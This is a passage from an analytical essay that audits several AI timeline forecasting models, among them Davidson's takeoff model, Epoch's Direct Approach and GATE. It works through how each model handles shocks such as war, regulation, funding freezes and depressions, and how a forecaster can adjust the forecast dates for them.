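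None of the model's random draws represents an interruption. Each run draws values such as the training requirement and the returns to software research (from 0.8 to 5) and keeps them to the end, apart from the switch at wake-up. A run can therefore have slow growth throughout, but not normal growth interrupted by four bad years.

Davidson would be surprised if chip production grew by less than 10% or more than 40% after wake-up. He explains that less than 10% feels "very low for a world that's trying its best to expand chip production". The range therefore describes uncertainty about how well a determined effort would go, and even its slow end doesn't account for a war or a blockade of Taiwan.

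According to Davidson's summary, published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the model also assumes that AGI comes from "improving and scaling up approaches within the current ML paradigm". He expects world output to grow steadily or slow down unless advanced AI or some comparable breakthrough arrives, which leaves no place for a depression. The impact dates explicitly leave out regulation, so readers have to make the whole correction for it themselves. The same applies to war and depression, but with less confidence. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch, read the model as conditional on no war and no regulation, which seems the safest reading.

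### Freezing the budgets by hand

Since the inputs are fixed for a whole run, a user can't directly simulate investors withholding funding from 2028 to 2033. But the research equations are simple enough to work out the effect on research by hand.

Suppose annual research budgets stop growing for five years, before wake-up and before AI does much of the research. Progress continues because each year of level spending still adds to the cumulative total, whereas the nearest equivalent in Cotra's model was a trend that stopped completely. If spending has long grown at a rate s, then n years at a constant budget multiply the total by 1 + s × n. For software, s is 20%, so five years double the total, and algorithms become 2^1.25, or about 2.4, times as efficient. Without the freeze, they would have become 3.5 times as efficient.

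When budgets start growing again, they start from a level five years behind, so the shortfall keeps widening. All figures in the table are in orders of magnitude:

| | Normal gain over five years | Shortfall when the freeze ends | Shortfall ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| FLOP per dollar | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

If effective compute normally grows by half an order of magnitude a year, and the growth in training budgets that contributes to this continues during the freeze, a system due at the end of the freeze arrives about half a year late. A system due ten years after that arrives about a year and a half late. The effect on chips is especially slow to appear, because five years of missing growth is small compared with decades of past research.

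A halt causes a much longer delay than the freeze. If the laboratories close for five years and then reopen at their old size, both gains disappear, 1.1 orders of magnitude in all, and every later date comes just over two years later. A depression is more like the freeze, and a strictly enforced ban on AI and chip research is more like the halt. People who say "a five-year pause" often don't specify which they mean.

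Either way, the delay also postpones wake-up, which depends on what AI can do rather than on the date, so the whole surge of investment starts late. The calculation leaves out this effect, AI's own contribution to research, and the model's assumption that returns shrink as technology nears its physical limits.

A ban on large training runs needs a different calculation, because it can leave chip production untouched. Davidson thinks that by about 2030 the largest run could grow by one to two orders of magnitude only by taking a bigger share of existing chips. If this room for growth is 1.5 orders of magnitude at wake-up, and a ban then freezes the size of the largest run for two years, the room widens to about 1.9 orders of magnitude, because the world's chips keep growing in number and quality at a combined rate of perhaps 47% a year. If the largest run's share then grows at Davidson's central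 rate of 75% a year, it takes almost six years after the ban to reach its maximum. At 450%, which he finds conceivable with enough effort, it takes about one year.

In the fast version he describes, one big actor buys most of a year's output from TSMC or NVIDIA, and its next training run is a hundred times larger than any before. He notes that scaling up early would prevent such a jump by leaving no room for it, but might also bring wake-up forward by years. A forecaster therefore can't infer much about the length of the delay from the length of a ban without also knowing what happens to the chips.

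### When users change the inputs

The model can react to changes in ways people don't expect. Davidson notes that if the requirement for AGI is held fixed, a faster takeoff means AGI comes later, because weaker systems have done less to speed up progress along the way. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of the draft advised him to flag this wherever it came up, since it "rears its head repeatedly".

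The oddest result comes from representing a shock as a change in the training requirement. Suppose a reader expects licensing rules to delay automation of the hardest jobs, so she raises the requirement for 100% automation from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP and leaves the requirement for 20% at 10^32. The gap between the two grows from four orders of magnitude to seven. The model places the point where AI can do about 1% of tasks half a gap below the 20% point, so that point drops from 10^30 to 10^28.5 FLOP. Early automation becomes easier and wake-up comes sooner, by about two and a half years when a critic ran this change. Licensing rules for the hardest jobs should not make investors excited sooner, so, as with Hobbhahn's reweighting, the training requirement is the wrong place to represent a political event.

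The critic also rewrote the curve so that the early thresholds didn't move, and the effect on wake-up disappeared, so it was an artifact of how the model draws the curve. A more fundamental objection was that the model treats its inputs as independent when in reality they affect each other. If poor data made the later tasks hard to automate, investors might lose confidence and cut their budgets, which would delay AGI further. The model can't produce that downturn, because after wake-up investment rises until it hits a ceiling.

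The reviewer also worried about deployment. Davidson had suggested representing practical obstacles to partial automation with a smaller gap between 20% and 100%, but the reviewer thought this would sometimes get the dynamics wrong. Explosive software growth requires the delay between inventing something and using it to shrink towards zero, so it can't happen if every improvement takes at least some months to put to work. A regulatory approval process with a minimum length would impose such a delay. The reviewer wanted Davidson either to argue that the delays would vanish or to model them.

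*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* also raises doubts about how far to trust any single run. Davidson varied one input at a time and kept the others at their default values, which can mislead if an input's effect depends on those values. Nobody had started the model in 2012 to see how well it predicted the following decade. The reviewer compared the project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity, but still considered it close to the best this kind of analysis could do. The reviewer guessed that AGI would come sooner, through some trick the model can't represent.

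### Newer inputs and a newer model

A later rerun, the *Takeoff speeds update*, moves the forecast for full automation from around 2040 to 2030 or before. Part of the change comes from faster growth in compute investment and algorithmic efficiency. The rest comes from a lower estimate of the training requirement, because AI systems could already automate roughly 1–10% of the tasks in AI research. The rerun calls the time between wake-up and full automation "crunch time" and suggests it may be starting.

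Those are percentages of AI research, not the whole economy, so they don't show that the model's 6% trigger has been met, but they do raise the possibility. A reader who believes that wake-up has already happened should treat today's investment boom as part of the forecast, not as a surprise that justifies an earlier date. If the boom then ended in a crash, that would depart from the model, and the reader would need to add the resulting delay to the forecast.

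Daniel Kokotajlo wrote most of the explanation of the framework in Davidson's post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. He now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose later model also lets AI speed up AI research. The forecasts in the group's 2026 updates are conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. A war, a treaty, a cautious regulator or a company that pauses its own training would break that condition, so the dates make no allowance for these events and readers have to add their own. Taken literally, the condition also rules out moving the date forward for a crash programme, since the forecast already assumes the fastest feasible progress.

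## The Direct Approach: a model date and its author's own later date

Epoch's Direct Approach has no feedback loop and no wake-up, so it is quicker to audit than Davidson's model. It is useful here mainly because Matthew Barnett, one of its two authors, published his own forecast in the same year. He gave one date assuming nothing terrible happens and another without that assumption, and he took neither directly from the model.

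### How long a text can pass for human

The method starts from the claim that if a skilled judge can't tell a system's work from a human expert's, the system must be at least as competent as the expert. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, illustrate this with chess. Suppose a grandmaster has to watch 250 moves, on average, before deciding reliably whether the player is a machine or another grandmaster. Most games end long before that, so the machine is probably about as good as a grandmaster. The number of samples the judge needs, here 250, is called the machine's k-performance.

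For a language model, the sample is a token, meaning a word or a piece of one. The model predicts each next token, and the worse its predictions fit human writing, the more evidence each token gives the judge. For a judge who starts at even odds and stops at 90% confidence, the number of tokens comes to roughly:

k = 1.76 × S / d

The evidence per token, d, is the part of the model's prediction error that further training could remove. The "slowdown", S, is how many times more text a human judge needs than a perfect statistician would. The 1.76 is the average amount of evidence needed to reach 90% confidence, measured in natural logarithms.

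The method takes d from a 2022 scaling law, under which d falls very slowly as training compute grows. A system therefore needs about 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute to last ten times as long against the judge. With the central values in Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a system trained with 10^25 FLOP, the largest scale reached by early 2023, could fool an expert for about 700 tokens, or 500 words. An average scientific paper is about 5,600 tokens long, and Epoch estimates that AI would become transformative once it could fool an expert for somewhere between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens. To last 21,000 tokens, the middle of that range on a log scale, a system would need nearly 10^35 FLOP.

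The answer is very uncertain because both k and S came from polls of Epoch's staff. Moving S from the low end of their estimates (about 10) to the high end (about 290) changes the requirement by more than nine orders of magnitude.

The result is an upper bound because a program can be competent without imitating humans, as when one beats everyone at Go while playing like no human. As with Cotra's estimate, there may be a route that needs less compute. In *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, the post that introduced the idea, Barnett put a hard upper bound at about 10^40 FLOP and his central estimate between 10^30 and 10^35. To adjust for the possible overestimate, the interactive model shrinks the distance between the requirement and 10^25, in orders of magnitude, to five-sevenths of its size, so a requirement of 10^35 becomes about 10^32. Epoch also lowered the probability of requirements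 close to 10^25, since runs of that size hadn't produced TAI.

The Direct Approach does not account for war or regulation. Its bound is generous for a technical reason, not to allow for years when such events slow progress.

### From a requirement to a year

The interactive model simulates many futures. In each one it draws a training requirement and a fixed trend for spending, chips and algorithms, then finds the first year in which

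algorithmic gain × dollars spent × FLOP per dollar > requirement

The probability of TAI by a given year is the share of futures that have passed this test by then. Spending on the largest run starts at about $60 million in 2023 and levels off as it nears a ceiling, which is also drawn at random. The median ceiling is about 0.14% of world output, or $165 billion at 2023 levels.

In the version most people quote, spending grows by 34% to 91.4% a year, algorithms improve by 0.35 to 0.75 orders of magnitude a year, and the median date for TAI is 2036. Epoch has since changed both ranges. Epoch gave each range below an 80% chance of containing the true value.

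| Input | Range | What Epoch based it on |
|---|---|---|
| Spending growth, until October 2023 | 34–91% a year | Trend for the very largest training runs |
| Spending growth, since then | 146–246% a year | Trend for all significant runs in its data |
| Algorithms, at first | 0.35–0.75 orders of magnitude a year | Poll of its staff |
| Algorithms, from July 2023 | 0.21–0.65 | Research on computer vision |
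| Algorithms, since October 2023 | 0.24–0.78 | Research on computer vision |
| Growth of world output | 0.4–4.75% a year | An OECD projection to 2060 |
| Spending ceiling | 0.0137–1.46% of world output | A tentative judgment |

The later algorithm ranges also include a multiplier, taken from another staff poll, for how well progress in computer vision carries over to transformative systems. With the current defaults, the median is 2029 and the probability of TAI by 2030 is 57%. Anyone who cites "the Direct Approach median" therefore has to give the version. Checking the defaults is harder because the written specification at the foot of Epoch's page still uses the old spending range.

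Neither document cites shocks as a reason for any of these ranges. The closest either comes to stating a condition is Epoch's remark that current trends, "if continued", will probably lead to AI with dramatic effects within several decades. Epoch adds that the results aren't the authors' all-things-considered views. In the audit's terms, wars, bans, pandemics and depressions are "not mentioned", and the remark about trends suggests that the reader should make the whole correction for them.

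A range can still cover an event by accident, so I checked the distributions. Even the low end of the old spending range has budgets growing by a third every year. The specification limits any decline to 1% a year, and almost no draw comes close to that, so the model contains no investment bust. World output does shrink slightly every year in about one future in twenty, which looks like a permanent depression, but output affects the date only through the spending ceiling. If output grows by 0.4% a year for a decade instead of 2.6%, the ceiling ends up a fifth lower, which delays the date by only two or three months.

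A funding freeze would delay TAI in this model, whereas five years without spending growth left Cotra's median at 2052. At central values, spending nears its ceiling around 2040 with the old range and around 2030 with the new one. Both dates fall after the median forecast for TAI, so a freeze would come while budgets are still driving progress. If better and more specialised chips add about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, a three-year freeze delays TAI in a typical future by a little under a year with the old range and almost a year and a half with the new one. The faster trend makes the forecast earlier and more dependent on investors.

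The current version gives a 10% chance that TAI comes after 2084 or never. This late tail comes mostly from futures that combine a very high compute requirement with low limits on spending or algorithmic progress, and it includes no allowance for disaster. Epoch warns that extrapolative models can overstate the chance of very long timelines. Until January 2024, Epoch drew its graphs on the assumption that TAI would arrive by 2100.

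### The tournament's inputs

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests). Some of its questions happened to cover inputs to timeline models. Hadshar, working with the institute, used the answers on spending and algorithms in the Direct Approach and kept Epoch's training requirement and chip trend unchanged.

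| | Epoch's defaults | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms (orders of magnitude a year) | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.2 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Cost of the largest run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Spending growth a year | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Median date for TAI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's probability of TAI by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Forecasters' own stated probability | – | 3.75% | 16% |

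(Hadshar lists the same 2036 median beside Epoch's earlier algorithm range. That the experts' date matches Cotra's 2052 is a coincidence.)

Slower spending growth explains most of the 29-year gap between 2036 and 2065, followed by slower algorithmic progress. The forecasters' reasons were mostly ordinary ones rather than general caution about a dangerous world. Some thought that training costs had stayed around $10 million for years, that technology companies were cutting back, or that training text was running short. A few considered shocks that would speed things up, such as a Manhattan Project-style effort or a race between the United States and China. The inputs therefore include some shocks, in both directions, but nobody can separate them from the rest. The superforecasters' spending trend was also too low. They expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, when Epoch's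 estimate for 2023 was already about $60 million.

In their answers on chip prices, forecasters listed a conflict over Taiwan, a global economic decline and outright catastrophe as reasons why computing might stay expensive. Hadshar couldn't use that question in the Direct Approach because it didn't match any of the model's inputs, but it did go into Cotra's model. Even there, war probably has little effect on the central result, since one team put the chance of the relevant catastrophes at around 5% and concluded that only its most extreme price forecasts should change.

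With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance of TAI by 2070, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. When the organisers asked the superforecasters directly, their median was 3.75%. For shocks alone to explain the difference, they would have to prevent TAI or delay it past 2070 in nine out of ten of the futures where the model predicts it by then. The superforecasters put catastrophe at around 5%, so they probably didn't believe that, even counting regulation and recessions.

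The gap has better explanations. The tournament had no question about how much compute TAI would need, and its organisers doubted that the forecasters would accept Cotra's assumptions. The survey also defined TAI as a year in which world output rises more than 15% above its previous peak, and an affordable training run doesn't by itself produce that growth. The same superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, so many of them seem to have expected capable AI without explosive growth. Some of the gap is noise, because the superforecasters gave 3.75% for such growth by 2070 but 3% by 2100, and the probability can't fall as the deadline gets later. The experts made the same mistake with 16% and 10%.

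### Barnett's two dates

In May 2023 Barnett gave his own view in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*. His definition of TAI is also demanding, requiring either that world output or energy use exceed its previous peak by 30% or that fewer than a billion people remain alive. "Assuming no substantial delays or large disasters such as war", he expected TAI within about 15 years, or by about 2038. A footnote states his conditions more fully than most forecasters do: no coordinated delays, no substantial regulation, no great-power war or comparable catastrophe, and no global depression. It also assumes that he isn't fundamentally mistaken about reality, such as by living in a simulation.

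Without those conditions, he gave a median of 20 to 30 years, which he changed to "more like 20" in a later version of the essay. The curve he published has a median of 2045, with an 18% chance of TAI before 2030 and 78% before 2100.

One reader mistook the interactive model for Barnett's all-things-considered forecast. Barnett replied that it wasn't his own view, and that it was conservative in some ways but aggressive in others because it ignores exogenous delays and model uncertainty. It is conservative because its compute requirement comes from an upper bound and because it assumes AI never speeds up its own development. In the same discussion, during a dispute over whether the chance of TAI by 2030 was 28% or 2%, Barnett described Davidson's model as conditional on "no coordinated delays, regulation, or exogenous events like war."

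The nine years between the model's date of 2036 and his own of 2045 are therefore the net effect of corrections in both directions. Some of the corrections that delay the date have nothing to do with shocks. He thought a finished training run would need another six to twelve months of fine-tuning and safety checks, then one to three years of deployment even without regulation.

The gap between Barnett's two personal dates is a closer guide to what he allowed for shocks. He told a reader that Davidson's model, with a requirement near his own, gave about 2032, and that he had added about four years because robots were still unimpressive. His conditional date is therefore roughly 2036. His other date, 2045, is about nine years later, and he didn't say how much of that gap was for delays and how much for model uncertainty. He also said he deliberately gave his curve a long tail to allow for high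 running costs, fine-tuning, safety evaluation and regulation.

Barnett's 2045 date already accounts for war and regulation, so a forecaster who starts from it should add nothing for them, or for ordinary deployment lags. A forecaster who starts from his 15-year figure, or from the Direct Approach's 2036 or 2029, has to add the full allowance for shocks.

These dates are what Barnett believed in 2023. He later raised his chance of TAI before 2030 from 2% to the 18% above, largely because the sliders he had used to draw the curve couldn't make it rise steeply enough after 2026. He also became slightly more doubtful that TAI would arrive this century and slightly more confident that training runs could grow fast. He then said he would leave the post mostly unchanged as a record of his thinking that year.

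He said he would very likely move to shorter timelines if growth in training compute clearly wasn't slowing. Compute for notable systems was then growing about 4.2-fold a year, and he expected that to slow before 2030. The largest training run grew from about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023 to about 4 × 10^26 in 2025, roughly fourfold a year. By his test, that points to a date earlier than 2045. But this is an inference from one trend, not a forecast he has made, so 2045 is best cited as his view in 2023.

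## GATE: an economy that plans its own investment

Barnett could allow for wars and regulation by pushing back his conditional date. That correction is harder to make in GATE, which he also helped write, because AI spending in GATE depends on what will happen years later, unlike in the other three models. A single planner sets spending for every year at once, taking the whole future into account. A war that might break out in 2035 ought to change what the planner does in 2025, and simply adding the war's delay to the finished forecast misses that change.

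### Buying compute

*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) has three parts. The first turns money into effective compute, the second turns effective compute into automated tasks, and the third turns automated tasks into economic output, part of which buys more compute. The simulation starts at the beginning of 2025, with world output at $110 trillion a year.

GATE's planner can invest in chips, in research on better chips or in research on better algorithms. Better algorithms get more out of every chip already running, whereas better chip designs only help with chips bought afterwards. The planner splits the resulting compute between training AI systems and running them. GATE treats training as one run that never ends, so the size of the largest run is the total compute used for training so far.

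Buying a lot of chips at once is expensive, because factories and supply chains take time to expand. GATE represents this with an adjustment cost that multiplies the basic price of new chips. At the default settings the multiplier is:

((2x + 1)^4 − 1) / 8x

Here x is the year's new chips as a share of those already installed. Replacing the 30% that wear out each year costs 2.3 times the basic price, and adding as many chips as are already installed costs ten times the basic price.

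With this formula, GATE would make rebuilding look far too slow after a war that destroys chips but spares the factories that make them. Suppose bombs destroy 90% of the chips, and the factories go on making enough to replace 30% of the old stock. That output is now three times the surviving stock, so the multiplier jumps from 2.3 to 100. GATE in effect treats the loss of chips as if most of the capacity to make them had been lost too.

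### Automation and output

The second part of the model links compute to the share of tasks AI can do, f. If c is the effective compute behind the best system, in orders of magnitude, the default settings give roughly:

f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (c − 30.6) / 5.9

The share stays at 10% until c reaches 30.6, then rises by about 15 percentage points per order of magnitude and reaches 100% at 36.5. Running a system for longer can substitute for up to 2.5 orders of magnitude of training. Automation therefore starts to rise once the largest training run passes about 10^28 FLOP, about 230 times its initial size, and is complete at about 10^34 FLOP.

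The third part is a standard growth model. With the default settings, output is:

Y = A × W^0.65 × K^0.35

K is ordinary capital, A is general productivity, which stays constant, and W is the work done by people and AI systems across all tasks. W is a kind of average that gives extra weight to whatever is scarce. This produces the same bottlenecks as in Davidson's full simulation, which economists call the Baumol effect. If AI supplied unlimited labour for a third of all tasks and nobody changed jobs, output would rise by only half. If the displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks, output would nearly double.

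### What the planner wants and knows

The planner stands in for every investor, company and government in the world. The lifetime welfare that it maximises is:

∫ e^(−(β − n)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) dt

In this formula, c is consumption per person. The discount rate β is 5% a year, so the planner values welfare next year at about 95% of welfare now. Population growth, n, is 0.25% a year. The parameter η, set at 1.45, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

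By default, the planner knows everything in advance, including that AI will eventually be able to do every task. A computer finds the plan by starting from a guess and adjusting it until welfare stops improving. The plan covers 80 years in one-year steps, but the model calculates welfare over about 160 years so that cutting off the sum doesn't distort the plan.

With that much foresight, GATE's planner invests heavily from the first day, long before AI pays for itself, whereas investors in Davidson's model wake up to AI's potential only when it can do 6% of tasks. In the launch announcement, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the model immediately puts 20% of world output into AI, nearly $20 trillion a year. Three months later, Potlogea and Ho's *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) gave the optimal investment for 2025 as $25 trillion and compared it with the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate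 project.

GATE already contains a mobilization many times larger than anything governments have proposed, so moving its dates forward for a crash programme like the Manhattan Project would count the programme twice. Its dates need to be corrected to later ones, because actual spending has been far below the planner's.

### Results by default

Epoch AI reported that even with modest returns to research, the world can gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades (by about 2045). During automation, the world economy grows at 2 to 20 times its recent average rate of about 3% a year. Much of the acceleration comes early. In the simulations Potlogea and Ho describe, growth can pass 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, though it passes 30% a year only when AI can do between 50% and 70% of them.

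The default run has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call "extremely unlikely".

The online documentation is the better source of settings for reproducing these results, because the paper gives some of them twice with different values. For example, the paper's limit on algorithmic gains is 10^4 in one place and 10^5 in another, while the documentation uses 10^4.

### What the authors leave out

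Erdil and colleagues list many limitations. The model leaves out technological progress outside AI, shortages of training data, competition between AI companies and new kinds of work for people to move into. It also leaves out robots, electricity supply and the difficulty of spreading one training run over ever more chips, which they think could become a constraint somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 FLOP.

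Near the end, GATE lists bottlenecks that a future version might include. One is "regulations that could restrict the automation of certain occupations", with lawyers and judges as examples. The audit therefore classifies occupational regulation as excluded by a stated condition, and public resistance to AI, war, pandemics and AI systems escaping human control as not mentioned.

The paper suggests that users could impose "caps" on large training runs, or tax hardware, to imitate regulation. Its tables of adjustable parameters contain neither, so a user would have to change the model itself. The planner would also know about the cap from the first year. If a five-year cap started in 2030, the planner could train more in 2029 and spend more on algorithms during the cap. Real companies might try the same thing, but few would know the dates five years in advance.

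### Three optional add-ons

GATE has three add-ons meant to make it less aggressive, and a reader looking for a shock term would naturally look there first.

The R&D wedge represents the fact that companies capture only part of the benefit of their research. By default, it makes the planner underestimate what research achieves by a factor of eight, and the planner never corrects this error during the run. The labour add-on stops workers from changing jobs when AI takes over their tasks. Both handicaps are fixed and apply every year.

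The third add-on concerns uncertainty, but only about how far automation can go. In the example that Epoch AI gives, investors start with a 50% chance that AI will never do more than half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it stops at 80%, and a 20% chance that it can do everything. Once AI passes the halfway mark, they drop the first possibility and spread its probability over the other two. The highest possibility always turns out to be the true one. (The documentation splits the discarded 50% evenly, which gives 55% and 45%. The formula in the paper scales the remaining chances up in proportion, which gives 60% and 40%.)

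None of the three is a shock term, which would set the economy back at a random moment. At best, the uncertainty add-on can imitate investors' fear of a permanent ban, such as one on automating more than 30% of tasks. The ban never arrives if the user includes full automation as a possibility, and it lasts forever if the user leaves that out, so none of the three can represent a ban that lasts six years.

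In GATE, the R&D wedge by itself barely changed first-year AI investment. When Potlogea and Ho combined it with a perceived 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks, investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%. So beliefs about the future can reduce current investment in the model by more than a third, even when they turn out to be wrong.

### A war that comes as a surprise

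The easiest war to represent in GATE is one the planner does not anticipate. A user can run the model up to the year of the war, cut the stocks of chips and capital, and solve it again from there. Algorithms and chip designs would survive as knowledge, and trained systems would survive if someone had kept a copy. The destruction therefore reduces the compute available in later years but not the size of the largest training run already completed.

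Doing this through the starting values can mislead, because GATE sets general productivity so that output in the first year matches the figure the user has entered. If a user halves the starting capital but leaves output at $110 trillion, the model raises productivity enough to make up for the lost capital. The suggested range for starting output is $105 trillion to $115 trillion, so even the lowest value is less than 5% below the default. A depression or a major war would need a value well outside that range.

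### A war that might come

It is strange to assume that war surprises a planner that otherwise knows everything, and unrealistic to assume it surprises investors, who do worry about a war over Taiwan. Suppose instead that the planner knows there is a constant hazard rate h of a war that wipes out all the returns on its investments, and that welfare after the war doesn't depend on what the planner did beforehand.

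The chance that the war hasn't happened by year t is e^(−ht). The planner should therefore multiply the welfare it expects in year t by that chance:

e^(−ht) × e^(−(β − n)t) = e^(−(β + h − n)t)

The right-hand side is the original formula with β + h in place of β. Welfare after the war adds a constant that no decision can change, so it doesn't affect which plan is best. A 2% annual hazard of losing everything therefore has the same effect on the plan as raising the discount rate from 5% to 7%, the top of the range Epoch suggests.

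In growth models of this kind, an investment is worth making if its annual return is at least β plus η times the growth rate of consumption per person. With consumption growing at 3% a year, the required return is 5% + 1.45 × 3%, or 9.35%. A trillion dollars spent on AI in 2025 must therefore return about $4.1 trillion if it pays off only in 2040. The 2% hazard raises the required return to 11.35%, and the same trillion must return about $5.5 trillion. Projects that would have returned $5 trillion no longer get built, and whatever AI progress they would have brought comes later, even if no war ever breaks out.

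Investment in GATE is especially sensitive to this effect because so much of it comes years before the returns. The size of the resulting delay depends on everything else in the model, so a user has to rerun GATE to find it. The new run shows the path of a world that fears war but hasn't had one yet. The chance that war breaks out before AI arrives requires a separate correction to the date, and making both adjustments doesn't count the war twice.

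The default of 5% might already leave some room for a hazard, though Epoch doesn't say so. Epoch based it on the discount rates that governments use for future consumption, which normally include an allowance for people being richer later. GATE's formula accounts for that separately, through η, so 5% is arguably high for impatience alone. A reader who thinks 3% is more accurate could treat the other two percentage points as the risk of losing everything.

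The shortcut assumes that the hazard is constant and unaffected by AI progress. If more powerful AI made war more likely, the planner could lower the risk by slowing down, and no single discount rate would capture that. The shortcut also discounts every kind of investment equally. That is reasonable for a nuclear war, but a permanent worldwide ban on AI would eliminate the returns on AI research without affecting returns on railways or housing.

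### A war that leaves something behind

Most wars destroy only part of an economy, and their effect on saving can't be captured just by adding a smaller amount to the discount rate. Economists study such losses in the literature on rare disasters, which Thomas Rietz and Robert Barro developed to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe bonds. The risk of a partial disaster makes saving less rewarding, because the war may destroy part of what investors save, but it also makes whatever is left more valuable to them, because the survivors will be poor.

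In the simplest growth model, where output is proportional to capital, the two effects combine into one formula. If a share s of all capital survives, the planner behaves as if its discount rate were:

β + h × (1 − s^(1−η))

Erdil and colleagues note that GATE gradually approaches this kind of growth as AI takes over more work, so the formula is a fair guide to the later years of a run. With β at 5%, η at 1.45 and a 2% annual hazard of war, it gives:

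| What survives the war | Discount rate the planner acts on |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the planner's saving can affect | 7.0% |
| 10% of all capital | 1.4% |
| 50% | 4.3% |
| 70% | 4.7% |
| 90% | 4.9% |

With GATE's default η, the threat of total loss makes the planner invest less, and the threat of partial loss makes it invest more. The 1.4% shouldn't be taken literally, since a real government facing ruin would have priorities other than saving. If η is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out, and below 1 the threat of partial loss also discourages investment. In François Gourio's work on disasters and recessions, a higher risk of disaster makes investment fall, but this result depends on people being more willing to postpone consumption than they are in GATE. Assuming that fear of war must slow AI investment therefore means making an assumption about η.

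The table also assumes that the war hits every kind of capital equally. If it destroys only chips, and chips are a small part of the world's wealth, the survivors aren't much poorer and the main effect is on chips. A 2% annual chance of losing half of them adds roughly one percentage point to the 30% depreciation GATE already assumes. The planner would buy slightly fewer chips and spend slightly more on algorithms, which bombs can't destroy, so on these assumptions anticipating a chip war has a much smaller effect than the war itself.

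### The reviews

Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, thought it would become a benchmark for how economists represent AI progress. He singled out the difference between better algorithms, which help every chip, and better chip designs, which don't. He recommended publication but had reservations about relying on a planner alone. With complete markets, a planner would make the same choices as a competitive economy, apart from the effects of research spillovers, so a planner is a reasonable starting point. But this approach leaves out taxes and subsidies on investment, which Golub thought could have large effects on timelines because investment decisions build on one another. Fear of an AI ban affects investors much as a tax would, so his point also applies to shocks.

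He also questioned the assumption behind the R&D wedge, that companies do too little AI research. Research can have harmful side effects, and he named political instability and loss of control over weapons and biohazards. Companies don't bear all of this harm, so slowing down might be better for society. A planner that took these harms into account might delay AI on purpose, but GATE's planner never has a reason to do so.

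Another early critic, who finds very fast growth plausible, objected that GATE leaves out regulatory, legal and social friction, and so omits the cases people most need help with, in which AI doesn't take off quickly. Potlogea and Ho partly anticipate this kind of complaint. They describe looking for whatever might "tame" the model, and worry that with each bottleneck they add, they may be forcing it towards the answer they want.

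That is a good reason not to adjust frictions until growth looks normal, but a weaker reason to leave out events with their own historical record. Researchers can estimate how often great powers go to war, or how long governments take to approve a new medical device, without looking at GATE's growth figures. The critic seems right here, at least for readers who want a date.

Potlogea and Ho don't know why actual AI investment is so far below the planner's. Their possible explanations include expected regulation, punitive taxes, doubts about robots, and conformism. If investors are holding back partly because they expect trouble, the spending trends that the other three models extrapolate are already lower as a result.

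Potlogea and Ho describe GATE's purpose as high-level qualitative insight, and the paper presents it as a tool for exploring scenarios. It is not meant to supply dates, but it is still useful here for comparing runs with and without a shock. Epoch AI warns that the computer doesn't always find the best plan and suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether a result holds up. The model also works in one-year steps, so a difference of a few months between two runs isn't meaningful.

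## Deciding whether an event lies outside the model

Folding a war into GATE's discount rate works only if the war's yearly probability stays the same regardless of AI progress. That assumption is reasonable for some events and plainly wrong for others, so anyone adding a shock to one of the four models has to decide whether it holds for that shock. Economists have long faced a similar problem with recessions, oil prices and wars.

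### What economists mean by a shock

In 1927 the Russian statistician Slutsky showed that adding up random events over time can produce waves that look very much like booms and slumps. Economists have looked for the random events behind real business cycles ever since. Ramey (2016), in *Macroeconomic Shocks and Their Propagation*, surveys that search and sets three conditions for calling something a shock:

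- Outside cause. Nothing that the model determines, now or earlier, brings the event about.
- Independence. The event is uncorrelated with other shocks, since otherwise nobody can tell which of them had which effect.
- Surprise. Nobody anticipated the event, or else it is news about something that will happen later.

When a war makes a government spend more and the central bank change interest rates, Ramey treats both changes as responses to one "primitive" shock, the geopolitical event that led to the war. On this view, they don't violate the assumption that shocks are independent. In a timeline forecast, a war over Taiwan is likewise one shock, even though it might change several inputs by bringing sanctions, a chip shortage and a depression. A forecaster who also includes the full probability of a depression as a separate event partly counts the war twice.

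The outside-cause condition is the hard one for AI forecasts, because a careless reader can make any event meet it. The variables in Cotra's model stand for real quantities, such as the size of the largest training run and the money behind it, and an event meets the condition only if those quantities don't affect it. A ban can therefore fail the condition even though no equation in the model produces one. Ramey similarly warns that government spending cuts aren't exogenous if the government made them because it expected weak growth, even when historians can document exactly when and why it made them.

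### A question to ask of any event

All four models track how advanced AI is and how much money goes into it. An event therefore meets the outside-cause condition for these models when it would be just as likely if AI were more advanced or better funded.

If AI progress doesn't affect an event's probability, the event is an exogenous shock, and the forecaster can give it a yearly probability that ignores AI. If AI progress does affect the probability but the model has no equation for that link, the event is omitted feedback, and its probability has to change as AI does. If the model has such an equation, the event is endogenous and the forecast date already reflects it.

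A forecaster can treat an event as exogenous if they would give it the same odds in two versions of 2032 that differ only in AI. In one, AI systems are no better than in 2026 and most investors have left the field. In the other, AI does much of the world's office work and is the main subject of government discussion.

### Eight cases

| Event | What AI progress does to its probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
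| Natural pandemic | Almost nothing, though AI may shorten the pandemic | Exogenous shock |
| Pandemic made with AI's help | Raises it | Omitted feedback |
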